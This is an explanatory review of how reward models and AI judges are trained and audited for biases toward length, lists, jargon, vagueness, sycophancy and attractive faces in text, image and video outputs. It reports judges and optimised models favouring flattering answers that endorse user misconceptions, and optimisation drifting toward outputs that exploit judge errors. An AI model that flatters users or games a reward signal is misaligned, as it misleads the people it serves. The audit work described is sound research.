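# Systematic biases in reward models and AI judges of text, images and video

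## How preference judges are made and what counts as a bias

A preference judge is a model that scores or ranks the outputs of other AI systems in place of a person. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and a company training a chatbot or an image generator needs to evaluate far more outputs than it can pay people to review. It therefore collects some human choices, trains a model to imitate them, and uses that model to judge the rest.

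The imitation goes wrong in systematic ways. Researchers have found judges that favour long answers, agreement with the user, vivid colours, attractive faces or a familiar writing style in cases where none of these makes the output better. Such preferences are biases, and they can reach finished products because judges are used both to rank AI systems and to guide their training. Auditing a judge means testing it for known biases, looking for others, tracing them to a source, predicting which will grow and checking whether corrections have worked. An auditor therefore needs to know how judges are made and what justifies calling a preference mistaken.

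### From a pick to a score

Preference judges are made from preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for one prompt and a label showing which one somebody preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Asked whether it knew who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious. The label does not record which of these qualities led to the preference.

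Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. To turn the choices into scores they most often rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an assumption about choice that dates from 1952. It gives every output *y* for a prompt *x* a hidden score *r*(*x*, *y*), and the chance of preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two scores:

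$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

If one answer scores 2 and the other 1, the formula gives the first answer a 73% chance of winning. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% because only the difference matters, so a single score means nothing by itself. A difference of 2 raises the chance to 88%, and equal scores make it 50%.

A reward model is a model trained on preference pairs to give each output such a score. Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. They then train the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula. If the labeller in the example chose the answer scoring 2, the penalty (the negative logarithm of the probability) is 0.31. If the labeller chose the other answer, the penalty is 1.31, and training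 pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

Liu and colleagues point out that, with a fixed set of features, fitting the model amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two outputs. The model can therefore give weight to any feature that helps to tell chosen outputs from rejected ones, whether people chose because of that feature or it merely accompanied something they wanted. If better answers are usually longer, length partly predicts quality, and the model may go on rewarding length in cases where longer answers are not better.

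The basic formula also assumes that all labellers share one scale of value, though they differ in expertise, attention and taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data come from labellers who work under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, and who may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

### Reward models and AI judges

A judge can also be made without special training. An AI judge is a general language model, or a vision-language model that reads both images and text, prompted to say which output is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared such verdicts with those of 58 experts and thousands of ordinary users. Strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another, and the use of AI judges spread widely.

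Reward models and AI judges overlap. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) also describes judges that developers fine-tune on human preferences or on a stronger model's verdicts, and panels in which several models debate. Developers can use an AI judge's choices to train another model, which is what reward models are used for.

The format still matters to an auditor because a reward model scores each output alone, so the order of the two outputs cannot affect it, whereas an AI judge usually sees both at once and may favour whichever comes first. Tan and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice with the order swapped, and counted a judge as wrong if its verdict changed. Outsiders can also trace the preferences of many reward models back to public training datasets. An AI judge built on a closed commercial model also has preferences from its general training, which outsiders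 cannot inspect.

### What the main image judges learned from

Image judges work the same way, except that the underlying network reads a picture together with its prompt. The first large sets of preference data came from people making pictures for themselves. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, trained the first Human Preference Score (HPS) on choices found in the chat logs of a Discord server, where users of the image generator Stable Diffusion picked one of several results to refine. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application that showed users two images, replaced the one they rejected and asked them to choose again. They trained their judge, PickScore, on these choices.

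Other teams recruited annotators and gave them criteria. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used a professional annotation company, while *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) used contractors with no special training in art. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) split the question of preference into several questions and introduced a trained model, the Multi-dimensional Preference Score (MPS). *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) added images from newer generators, good photographs from the internet and choices by users of the commercial generator Midjourney.

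| Judge | Who chose | Choices | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS (Wu and colleagues) | 2,659 Discord users | 25,205 | Pick an image to refine |
| PickScore (Kirstain and colleagues) | 4,375 users of the web application | 583,747 | Pick the image they preferred, or declare a tie |
| ImageReward (Xu and colleagues) | Annotators from a data company | 136,892 | Rate match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank |
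| HPSv2 (Wu and colleagues) | 57 contractors, including checkers | 798,090 | Rank, with beauty and fidelity ahead of match to the prompt |
| MPS (Zhang and colleagues) | 198 crowd workers, including inspectors | 918,315 | Score beauty, detail, match to the prompt and overall quality separately |
| HPSv3 (Ma and colleagues) | 9 to 19 annotators a pair, plus Midjourney users | 1.17 million | Pick by beauty, match to the prompt and coherence |

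The last column matters more than the sizes. For the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the HPSv2 guidelines told annotators to rank an image with elf ears instead of horns above one that was blurred and badly formed. Their general rule was that a more beautiful and faithful-looking image wins even if its rival fits the prompt better. A judge trained on such rankings is therefore reproducing its training data correctly when it overlooks a missing detail in a beautiful image. PickScore shows a similar tendency without any such rule. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that it often chose prettier images than CLIP, the image–text matching model they had started from, and that these were sometimes less faithful to the prompt.

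More recent collections are larger. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on around 5 million votes from the public Arena leaderboard, covering more than 100 image generators. Its developers say that it captures overall preference but does not explicitly check whether an image follows the prompt, and they add separate rewards for prompt-following.

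### Evaluation and optimisation

Judges have two uses, the first of which is evaluation. A developer runs several systems on the same prompts and reports which system's outputs the judge scores highest or prefers most often. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists filtering datasets and finished images as similar tasks. In these tasks, a biased judge ranks systems in the wrong order or discards the wrong data.

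In optimisation the judge's score becomes the target. The simplest method is best-of-N. The system draws N outputs from the base policy, which is the generating model before anyone has optimised it against the judge, and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x, y)$$

Xu and colleagues, for instance, used ImageReward to pick the best of 64 images. This method leaves the generator unchanged and shows the user only the chosen image.

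The alternative is to retrain the generator itself so that it produces high-scoring outputs at the first attempt. Developers who do this usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective, for each prompt, as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

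Here π is the new policy, the first term is its average score, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of the base policy. The number β is the optimisation strength. When β is close to zero, the penalty dominates and the policy hardly changes. As β grows, the score counts for more relative to the penalty. Liu and colleagues write the same objective with a penalty weight τ, which equals 1/β, so a larger τ keeps the new policy closer to the base policy. The penalty is included because the judge is imperfect, and without it the policy may drift towards outputs that score well because of the judge's mistakes.

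Raising N or β concentrates the results among the outputs the judge scores highest, so a preference too slight to change a leaderboard's rankings can still determine what users see. Shapira and colleagues show that optimisation can amplify a bias in this way, and they trace the bias to the learned reward.

### When a preference is a bias

An attribute is any describable feature of an output, such as its length or the vividness of its colours. A judge has a bias when it consistently prefers an attribute beyond what quality or considered human judgement supports. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) similarly defines length bias as favouring longer responses "despite comparable or lower task-related quality".

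A judge may have good reason to favor length or vividness, since a longer answer may contain a step that the short one left out, and people may really like vivid pictures. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one attribute at a time and asked both judges and people to choose. The judges preferred answers rewritten as lists in 89.5% of cases, but people liked the lists too, and the reward models among the judges disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For vague answers and for needless jargon, the disagreement exceeded 50%. The strength of a preference (its skew) is therefore separate from its distance from human opinion (its miscalibration), and skew is evidence of bias only when compared with a standard outside the judge.

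Verified correctness is the firmest standard available for testing a judge. Tan and colleagues collected 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge, each with one answer verified as correct and one that was wrong. A single model wrote both answers in each pair, so that style would give little hint of which was correct. They propose that a judge should first consider whether an answer follows the instruction, then whether its facts and logic are right, and only then its style. For example, if the question is what the capital of Spain is, "Barcelona" should beat "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't attempt the question.

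Checking a judge's verdicts against correct answers cannot reveal bias where no correct answer exists, as with most pictures and much writing, or where both answers are correct and differ only in manner. It also does not distinguish bias from inability. A judge that accepts a faulty proof may have been swayed by its confident tone, or may have been unable to follow the algebra. Only a consistent preference for some attribute is evidence of bias.

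When a task has no answer key, researchers usually judge correctness by the majority vote of human annotators. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three votes on each pair. Such a majority is less reliable than it looks. In the ImageReward data, two annotators agreed on about 65% of pairs. If all pairs were equally hard and the annotators independent, each annotator would agree with the wider population's majority about 77% of the time, and a majority of three would do so about 87% of the time. A judge that always agreed with the population's majority would then be marked wrong on about 13% of pairs. Real pairs vary in difficulty, however. Among the HPSv2 annotators, agreement ranged from about 62% for some pairs of generators to 93% for others, and was lowest where the generators were close in quality.

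Pooling the votes can also make the judge look better than it is. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) examined AI judges on three benchmarks, with tasks such as summarising code, and found that comparison with a pooled label often made them seem to match or beat people. When human raters faced the same test, they did better overall on all three. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the choice of annotator population changes the supposedly correct label for many individual items. Some of the consensus in image data also comes from selection. Zhang and colleagues disqualified candidates who differed greatly from the majority in a trial round, and Ma and colleagues trained on the annotated pairs where annotator confidence exceeded 95%.

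A deeper objection is that the majority may share the bias. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) found that people tended to rank the more attractive of two real photographed faces higher even when asked only about image quality. A judge that copied these rankings perfectly would have no miscalibration, but it would still be wrong about image quality. This is why the definition refers to *considered* human judgement. People's quick choices can differ from the ones they would defend on reflection, and most datasets record only the quick choices.

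The remaining standard is the instruction that the judge should have followed. If a user asks for an ugly or unsettling picture and gets one, a judge that marks it down for ugliness has failed, even if most people would rather look at something else. *Position* (2025), a paper against training image models towards one universal idea of beauty, reports that reward models do penalise such images. This standard can't identify bias in qualities that the prompt leaves open. A prompt for "a photo of a face" doesn't specify age, beauty or lighting, so a plain face and a handsome one both satisfy it, and the standard can't show that a judge that consistently prefers one of them is biased.

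Whether a preference counts as a bias also depends on whether the judge is assessed against the developer's instructions or the user's. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for portraits built specifically to optimise facial attractiveness, alongside separate rewards for matching the prompt and for general aesthetics. The developer intended the portrait reward to favour attractive faces, but that preference is a defect for a user who asked for an ordinary-looking person.

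An audit therefore has to state its standard before it reports a bias, and overall accuracy is a poor substitute for that standard. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges of text and found a length bias in all but one, Skywork. A single figure for agreement with human labels can hide such differences. Whether a bias is acceptable depends on how the judge will be used. A preference for answers with many references might suit a literature search tool but be a nuisance in a chatbot.

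## Testing a judge for a suspected bias with matched pairs

An auditor who suspects that a judge favours some attribute can test for this with matched pairs. Each pair is two versions of one output that differ, as far as possible, only in that attribute, so a consistent preference suggests that the judge is responding to it. The auditor picks prompts for which the attribute should not matter, makes the pairs and has the judge score both versions in each. People then choose the version they prefer from each pair, and the auditor compares their choices with the judge's.

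The prompts should suit the bias being tested. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, list structure and jargon on 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare chatbots. An answer can flatter a user's opinion only if the user has expressed one, so to test sycophancy they generated 100 questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" To test vagueness, they used questions about research on language processing. These call for specific answers, so a preference for vague ones would be a clear fault.

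### Why correlation misleads

A cheaper test would skip the editing. The auditor would sort existing outputs into those with the attribute (*w* = 1) and those without it (*w* = 0), and subtract one average score from the other. The result is the reward gap:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} r(x_i,y_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} r(x_i,y_i)$$

Here *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of outputs in the two groups. The gap shows which outputs score higher but not why, because attributes are correlated. For example, a hypothetical judge might give 2 points to a correct answer and none to a wrong one, regardless of length. If 80% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones are correct, long answers average 1.6 points and short ones 0.8. The gap of 0.8 looks like a length bias, but padding an answer would not change its score.

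An auditor could try to adjust for correctness statistically, but would then have to identify and measure every other attribute that correlates with length. Matched pairs make this unnecessary, provided that the editing changes only the length.

### Rewriting both versions

For text, auditors usually ask a language model to do the editing. The obvious method is to compare the original answer with a rewrite that differs in one attribute, such as length. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that this method is unreliable because language models also make changes they weren't asked for. GPT-4o nearly always fixed spelling mistakes, whatever it was asked to change. The comparison then mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of better spelling.

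Their remedy, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE), is to rewrite twice. If the original has the attribute, the model first removes it and then, working from that new version, puts it back. The auditor compares the two rewrites and leaves the original out. If the original lacks the attribute, the model adds it first and then removes it. Call the rewrite that has the attribute *y*⁺ and the one that lacks it *y*⁻. The difference for each output is then

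$$\delta_i = r(x_i, y_i^{+}) - r(x_i, y_i^{-})$$

and the estimated effect of the attribute is the average of these differences.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added spelling mistakes only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would therefore suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. As the researchers added more mistakes, the reward gap and the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, but RATE's double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

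The errors cancel under two assumptions. The first is that the rewriting model makes the same kinds of unrequested change in both directions, so that it is no likelier to fix spelling when adding the attribute than when removing it. The second is that these changes add to the score independently of the attribute. The score then splits into two parts,

$$r = g(x, w, z) + h(x, \xi)$$

where *z* stands for everything that rewriting leaves alone and ξ for whatever it may disturb. Both rewrites have the same expected value of *h*, so subtracting one from the other leaves *g*(*x*, 1, *z*) − *g*(*x*, 0, *z*), which is the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient for the method to work, and do not claim that real rewrites always meet them.

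Across several real reward models, length appeared to have a much larger effect when measured by the reward gap than by RATE. The second rewrite is cheap, since producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60. Bharadwaj and colleagues adopted the protocol for their own pairs.

### Skew, miscalibration and average score difference

Let Δ be the judge's score for *y*⁺, the version with more of the attribute, minus its score for *y*⁻. Let *h* be 1 if most of the human raters preferred *y*⁺, and 0 otherwise. For *N* pairs, three figures summarise the test:

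$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0]$$

$$\text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

$$\text{Average score difference} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Human skew is the average of the *h* values.

The following numbers are invented. An auditor makes 100 pairs and obtains these choices:

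| | Humans prefer the altered version | Humans prefer the other version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge prefers the altered version | 38 | 32 | 70 |
| Judge prefers the other version | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The judge's skew is 70% and the human skew is 45%. In 32 of the 100 pairs, only the judge prefers the version with the attribute, and in 7 only the humans do. Miscalibration is therefore 39%, and the 25-point difference between the skews is 32 minus 7. If the judge and the humans had the same overall preference, the 39 disagreements would split about evenly, and a split as lopsided as 32 to 7 would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tests, so this judge leans towards the attribute more than people do.

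Miscalibration alone does not show that a judge overvalues an attribute. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, the judge and the humans both preferred the altered version in 38, only the judge preferred it in 20, and only the humans preferred it in another 20. Miscalibration would be 40% because they disagreed on 40 pairs, but both would have a skew of 58%, so the disagreement would not come from the judge overvaluing the attribute.

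Unlike skew, the average score difference also reflects the size of the preference. If an edit raises the score by 0.1 in 90 pairs and lowers it by 2 in the other 10, skew is 90% but the average difference is −0.11. Reward models use different scales, so Reber and colleagues divide the difference by the spread of the scores before comparing models.

An AI judge that only picks a winner gives no scores to average. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) therefore record 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 for a tie and 0 otherwise. They also replace the human raters with a strong AI judge, and count an attribute as a bias when the reward model favours it and the AI judge does not. Replacing the raters makes large tests affordable, but the method cannot detect a bias that the reward model and the AI judge share.

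Position and ties can distort these figures. Swapping the order of the two versions reduces position bias, and *Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) measures what remains as the difference between how often the judge picks the first and second outputs. Ties matter most for judges with coarse scores. In *IsoVRBench*, a benchmark for video reward models, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that VisionReward gave both videos the same score in 21% of pairs. It ranked seventh of nine reward models when they counted ties as errors and second when they excluded ties.

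### Editing pictures and video

For images, an image editor replaces the rewriting model. Mannering and colleagues started from 100 photographs of faces and altered 40 attributes one at a time, including hair colour, pale skin and attractiveness. They made each edit at four randomly chosen strengths, producing 16,000 images, and measured the correlation between the score and the strength of the edit. Correlation is more reliable here than in a collection of finished outputs because the researchers set the strength independently of the original photograph.

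An image judge's score may partly reflect how well the image fits its caption, so Mannering and colleagues repeated the test with an empty caption, with "a photo of a face" for every image, with a template that named the edited attribute, and with captions from a language model. They also scored the images with two control models that had not been trained on human preferences. Four of the five preference judges showed a link between attractiveness and score with every kind of caption, and the control models showed no comparable pattern.

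The editor might still have produced cleaner pictures for some attributes than for others, in which case the judges would have been responding to image quality. To check, the team tested unedited photographs, and more attractive faces still scored higher. Editing flaws can't explain that result, but correlation is again a problem, since attractive people in photographs may also have better lighting or make-up. The two tests cover each other's weaknesses, but neither gives a miscalibration figure, because the human raters ranked a separate set of faces and not the edited pairs.

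Video allows tighter control, because an auditor can rearrange existing frames without generating anything new. *DenseDPO* (2025) describes a test on 10,000 five-second videos, in which the altered version repeats a single frame throughout. *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds intermediate steps. One version keeps every second frame and shows it twice, another keeps every fourth frame and shows it four times, and the last is frozen on the first frame. All run as long as the original. The intermediate steps help because a judge may penalise a frozen clip and still miss a mild stutter.

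Their main figure is the share of cases in which one of the three slowed versions, rather than the original, gets the highest score. A judge that picked at random among the four would choose a slowed version 75% of the time, so the 76% they report for the reward model VideoReward does not by itself establish a preference for stillness. Comparing the original with one altered version at a time avoids this problem.

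Li, He and colleagues counted an edit as valid only if people could see it, it changed only the intended property, and the result looked like something a generator might produce. For each kind of edit, they had people check 45 pairs, along with eight pairs of identical clips. The raters called all 64 identical pairs ties, which suggests that they were paying attention and not inventing differences.

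The second condition was harder to check. For one edit, which regenerated the motion between fixed frames, the researchers asked raters about visual quality alone. When the raters watched whole clips, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. When they saw single frames instead, they judged 41 of 45 pairs equal. The jerky motion had affected their opinion of the picture, so anyone who checked only whole clips would have wrongly concluded that the edit damaged the images.

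Once people have confirmed that a type of edit makes videos worse, Li, He and colleagues treat the original as the right answer in every later pair, without collecting new human labels. This works for shuffled or stuttering video, where nearly everyone prefers the original, but would not work for lists or vivid colours, which people may like.

### What can go wrong

The most common problem is an edit that changes more than one thing. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate length bias with a plain sentence on the benefits of exercise and a longer version of it. The longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so a judge that prefers it may be rewarding detail or jargon rather than length. In their example of vagueness, the specific answer is ordinary prose and the vague one is a series of labelled headings, so the two also differ in format. *Robust Reward Modeling via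 Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes the same risk in machine-generated training pairs.

A second rewrite does not help when the unwanted change depends on the direction of the edit. In one example from Reber and colleagues, an answer listed what a criminal justice degree can do for a student. When asked for a negative tone, GPT-4o changed it to a list of what the degree is *unable* to do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the answer positive again. RATE would attribute the whole drop to tone, even though the negative version also changed the facts. Some attributes also do not suit some texts. A neutral question about folding clothes was rewritten to ask whether the user wanted them "annoyingly the same size".

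Results can also depend on which model does the rewriting. Wang and colleagues used three models from different companies and found that the resulting score changes were positively correlated. They also asked a language model to guess the attribute from the pairs alone, and it usually guessed correctly. These checks are reassuring but not independent, because GPT-5 mini both rewrote answers and rated the quality of the pairs. Wang and colleagues also compared each rewrite with the original answer, instead of rewriting twice, and relied on an instruction not to correct existing mistakes. If all three models tidied the text a little anyway, their score changes would agree but would partly reflect the tidying instead of the attribute.

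The strength of an edit also affects the result. Li, He and colleagues degraded videos by giving the generator fewer steps to remove noise. Cutting the steps from 16 to 8 raised the accuracy of eight of the nine reward models by 7 to 14 points. A weak edit may therefore miss a preference that a stronger one would reveal, and a skew of 60% is hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports how large the edit was.

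Some preferences appear only for certain prompts. Wang and colleagues tested seven kinds of formatting on the reward model Skywork-V2-8B. Over 512 varied prompts it favoured only bold type, but over 64 requests for how-to guides it strongly favoured lists as well. An audit using only the varied prompts would have missed the preference for lists. That preference may not be a bias, since numbered steps often make instructions easier to follow, and only human choices on the same how-to pairs could settle the question. The choice of prompts may also help explain why Bharadwaj and colleagues found a strong preference for lists on short questions, though they tested different models and used different rewriting instructions.

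Human samples are usually small. With 100 pairs, the 39% miscalibration in the invented example has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 49%, and the 25-point difference in skew could be anywhere from 14 to 36 points. Changes are even harder to measure. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models, miscalibration for sycophancy rose by 3.8 points, but the interval ranged from a fall of 11 points to a rise of almost 19. Collecting more votes on the same pairs helps less than it seems to. Li, Gao and colleagues gathered 500 votes from only 25 people and 30 source videos, but calculated their narrow intervals as if every vote were independent.

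The labels may be unreliable too. Bharadwaj and colleagues report agreement among their three raters, scoring a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one split as two-thirds. Agreement for length was 71.9%, which means that all three raters agreed on only about 16% of the pairs with a clear majority. Random voting would produce unanimous agreement 25% of the time, or somewhat less often if raters could also declare a tie. The raters did prefer the shorter answers overall, and that preference may well be real. But miscalibration depends on the label for each pair, so for length it partly measures noise in the human votes.

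## Length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user in text judges

People share some of the best-known biases of text judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 finding that people perceived longer summaries as better. Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that an answer's length correlated with its label in preference datasets. Sharma and colleagues (2024), at the AI company Anthropic, found that matching the user's beliefs strongly predicted which answers people had chosen in the company's preference data. When users repeated a common misconception, both people and the reward model behind the chatbot Claude 2 sometimes preferred a well-written answer that endorsed it to a truthful one.

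To learn whether judges only copy such tastes or exaggerate them, researchers need both to choose between the same answers.

### Judges and people on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues made this comparison for five attributes, using 100 human-labelled matched pairs for each. They tested three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and four reward models. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs, so a fault in that collection could affect all four.

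| Attribute added | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Pairs on which all three raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| List structure | 89.5% | About as often | 42% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 57% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 22% |

The last column covers only pairs with a clear majority, where random votes would give 25%.

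The reward models tended to score longer answers higher, but people tended to prefer shorter ones and picked the longer version in only 30 of 89 pairs. Random voting would produce a share that low less than once in 100 tests.

The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, which counts as a bias towards jargon only because people chose it far less often. The models' choices also had little relation to people's. They disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs, while a judge that picked the jargon version at random at the same rate would disagree on about 49%.

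To test vagueness, the researchers instructed the rewriting model to write an overview that sounded comprehensive and touched briefly on many aspects of the topic, so the test measured a preference for breadth without depth. Three of the researchers rated these pairs themselves because the questions required expertise. They agreed with one another more than the raters of any other attribute did, but they knew the study's purpose.

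People shared the preference for lists, but there is some doubt about what the compared pairs contained. The paper's appendix prints the same instruction for removing list structure as for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying mistake, since agreeable wording alone would hardly explain a preference of 89.5%.

The AI judges differed most visibly from people on sycophancy. They chose the more agreeable answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people. The three people who rated each pair agreed with each other about as often as coin tosses would, which suggests that most people hardly cared about flattery. If they had liked it in half the pairs and disliked it in the other half, they would usually have agreed. The edits were mild, since the rewriting model was instructed not to be "over the top". The AI judges also favored vague answers more often than people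 did, and their choices on length were among the furthest from people's.

The reward models chose sycophantic answers as often as people did overall, but they disagreed with the majority of people on 41% of individual pairs. Much of this disagreement may be noise in the human votes.

### When padding costs a correct answer its win

Because opinions differ on how long an answer should be, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured length bias on grade-school maths problems, where solutions can be judged by correctness. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution per problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then told the same model to add explanation and context to the correct solution but keep the answer, which brought the average length to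 477 words.

Fein and colleagues then counted how often a reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one, first with the short version and then with the padded one. A judge without a length bias should do equally well both times. They tested a 2023 OpenAssistant reward model, built on the language model DeBERTa, and four much newer ones that rank near the top of the reward model benchmark RewardBench 2.

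| Reward model | Short correct answer wins | Padded correct answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when the two were of similar length. Although it was the worst of the five judges, it had the highest accuracy on padded answers because the correct answer was also the long one, so an evaluation that used only those pairs would have ranked it first.

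The newer models made the opposite mistake. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, padding the correct solution raised the incorrect one's share of wins from 19% to 44%. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since developers had curated these models' training data to remove a preference for length. Alternatively, the padding may have introduced errors or clutter that deserved a lower score. People in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues also disliked padding. But a reader who finds a correct solution tedious would still prefer it to a wrong one, so the penalty is a bias when it makes the wrong solution win.

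The correlation between length and score would not have shown the reversal. On RewardBench 2, all five models tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer models and 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool answers to different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers and also make high scores easier to get. When Fein and colleagues had the models score 64 candidate answers to each prompt in another set, the correlation within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value.

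### Length in AI judges

AI judges also differ in whether they favor longer answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five of them 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The judges could declare a tie, which was the right verdict. The share of pairs won by the longer answer minus the share won by the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, a difference of six wins in favor of the shorter answer, which is too few to establish a preference.

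Soumik also cut 25 answers short, so that the longer version was more complete. All five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of these pairs. A judge can therefore recognise missing content and still reward filler, and a test that used only truncated answers would not have shown the difference between Llama and Claude.

A preference for longer summaries is harder to interpret because a longer summary usually covers more of the article. Zarei and colleagues had four language models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and asked four AI judges to compare the results. The longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which a judge picked a winner, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. After the researchers made every summary about a tenth as long as its article, the longer one won 57%, and the average difference was about one word. The drop shows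 that much of the judges' preference was associated with length, but not how much of it was mistaken, because shortening a summary also removes content and no people judged these pairs.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of ordinary chatbot answers in seven languages. People and twelve AI judges compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. On average, the judges chose it in 64.9% of comparisons and people in 60.2%.

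| Language | Pairs | People chose the longer answer | Judges chose the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 200 | 77.0% | 74.2% |
| Urdu | 200 | 63.9% | 72.1% |
| French | 103 | 60.5% | 63.6% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 59.5% | 58.8% |
| English | 1,242 | 53.9% | 61.4% |
| Spanish | 86 | 53.6% | 62.5% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 52.7% | 61.6% |

The judges chose the longer answer more often in Hindi than in any other language, but Hindi is also one of the two languages in which they chose it less often than people did. Three small models that often failed to return a usable verdict account for part of this shortfall. Without them, the judges chose the longer answer more often than people did, by half a point or less in Hindi and Yoruba and by about 11 points in Spanish and Urdu. Outside English, the pairs come from only 19 or 20 instructions per language, and the systems that wrote the answers also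 differ, so the variation may not reflect the languages themselves.

The amount by which judges exceed people varies as much by judge as by language. It was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, 9.9 for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.7 for GPT-5 and 2.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

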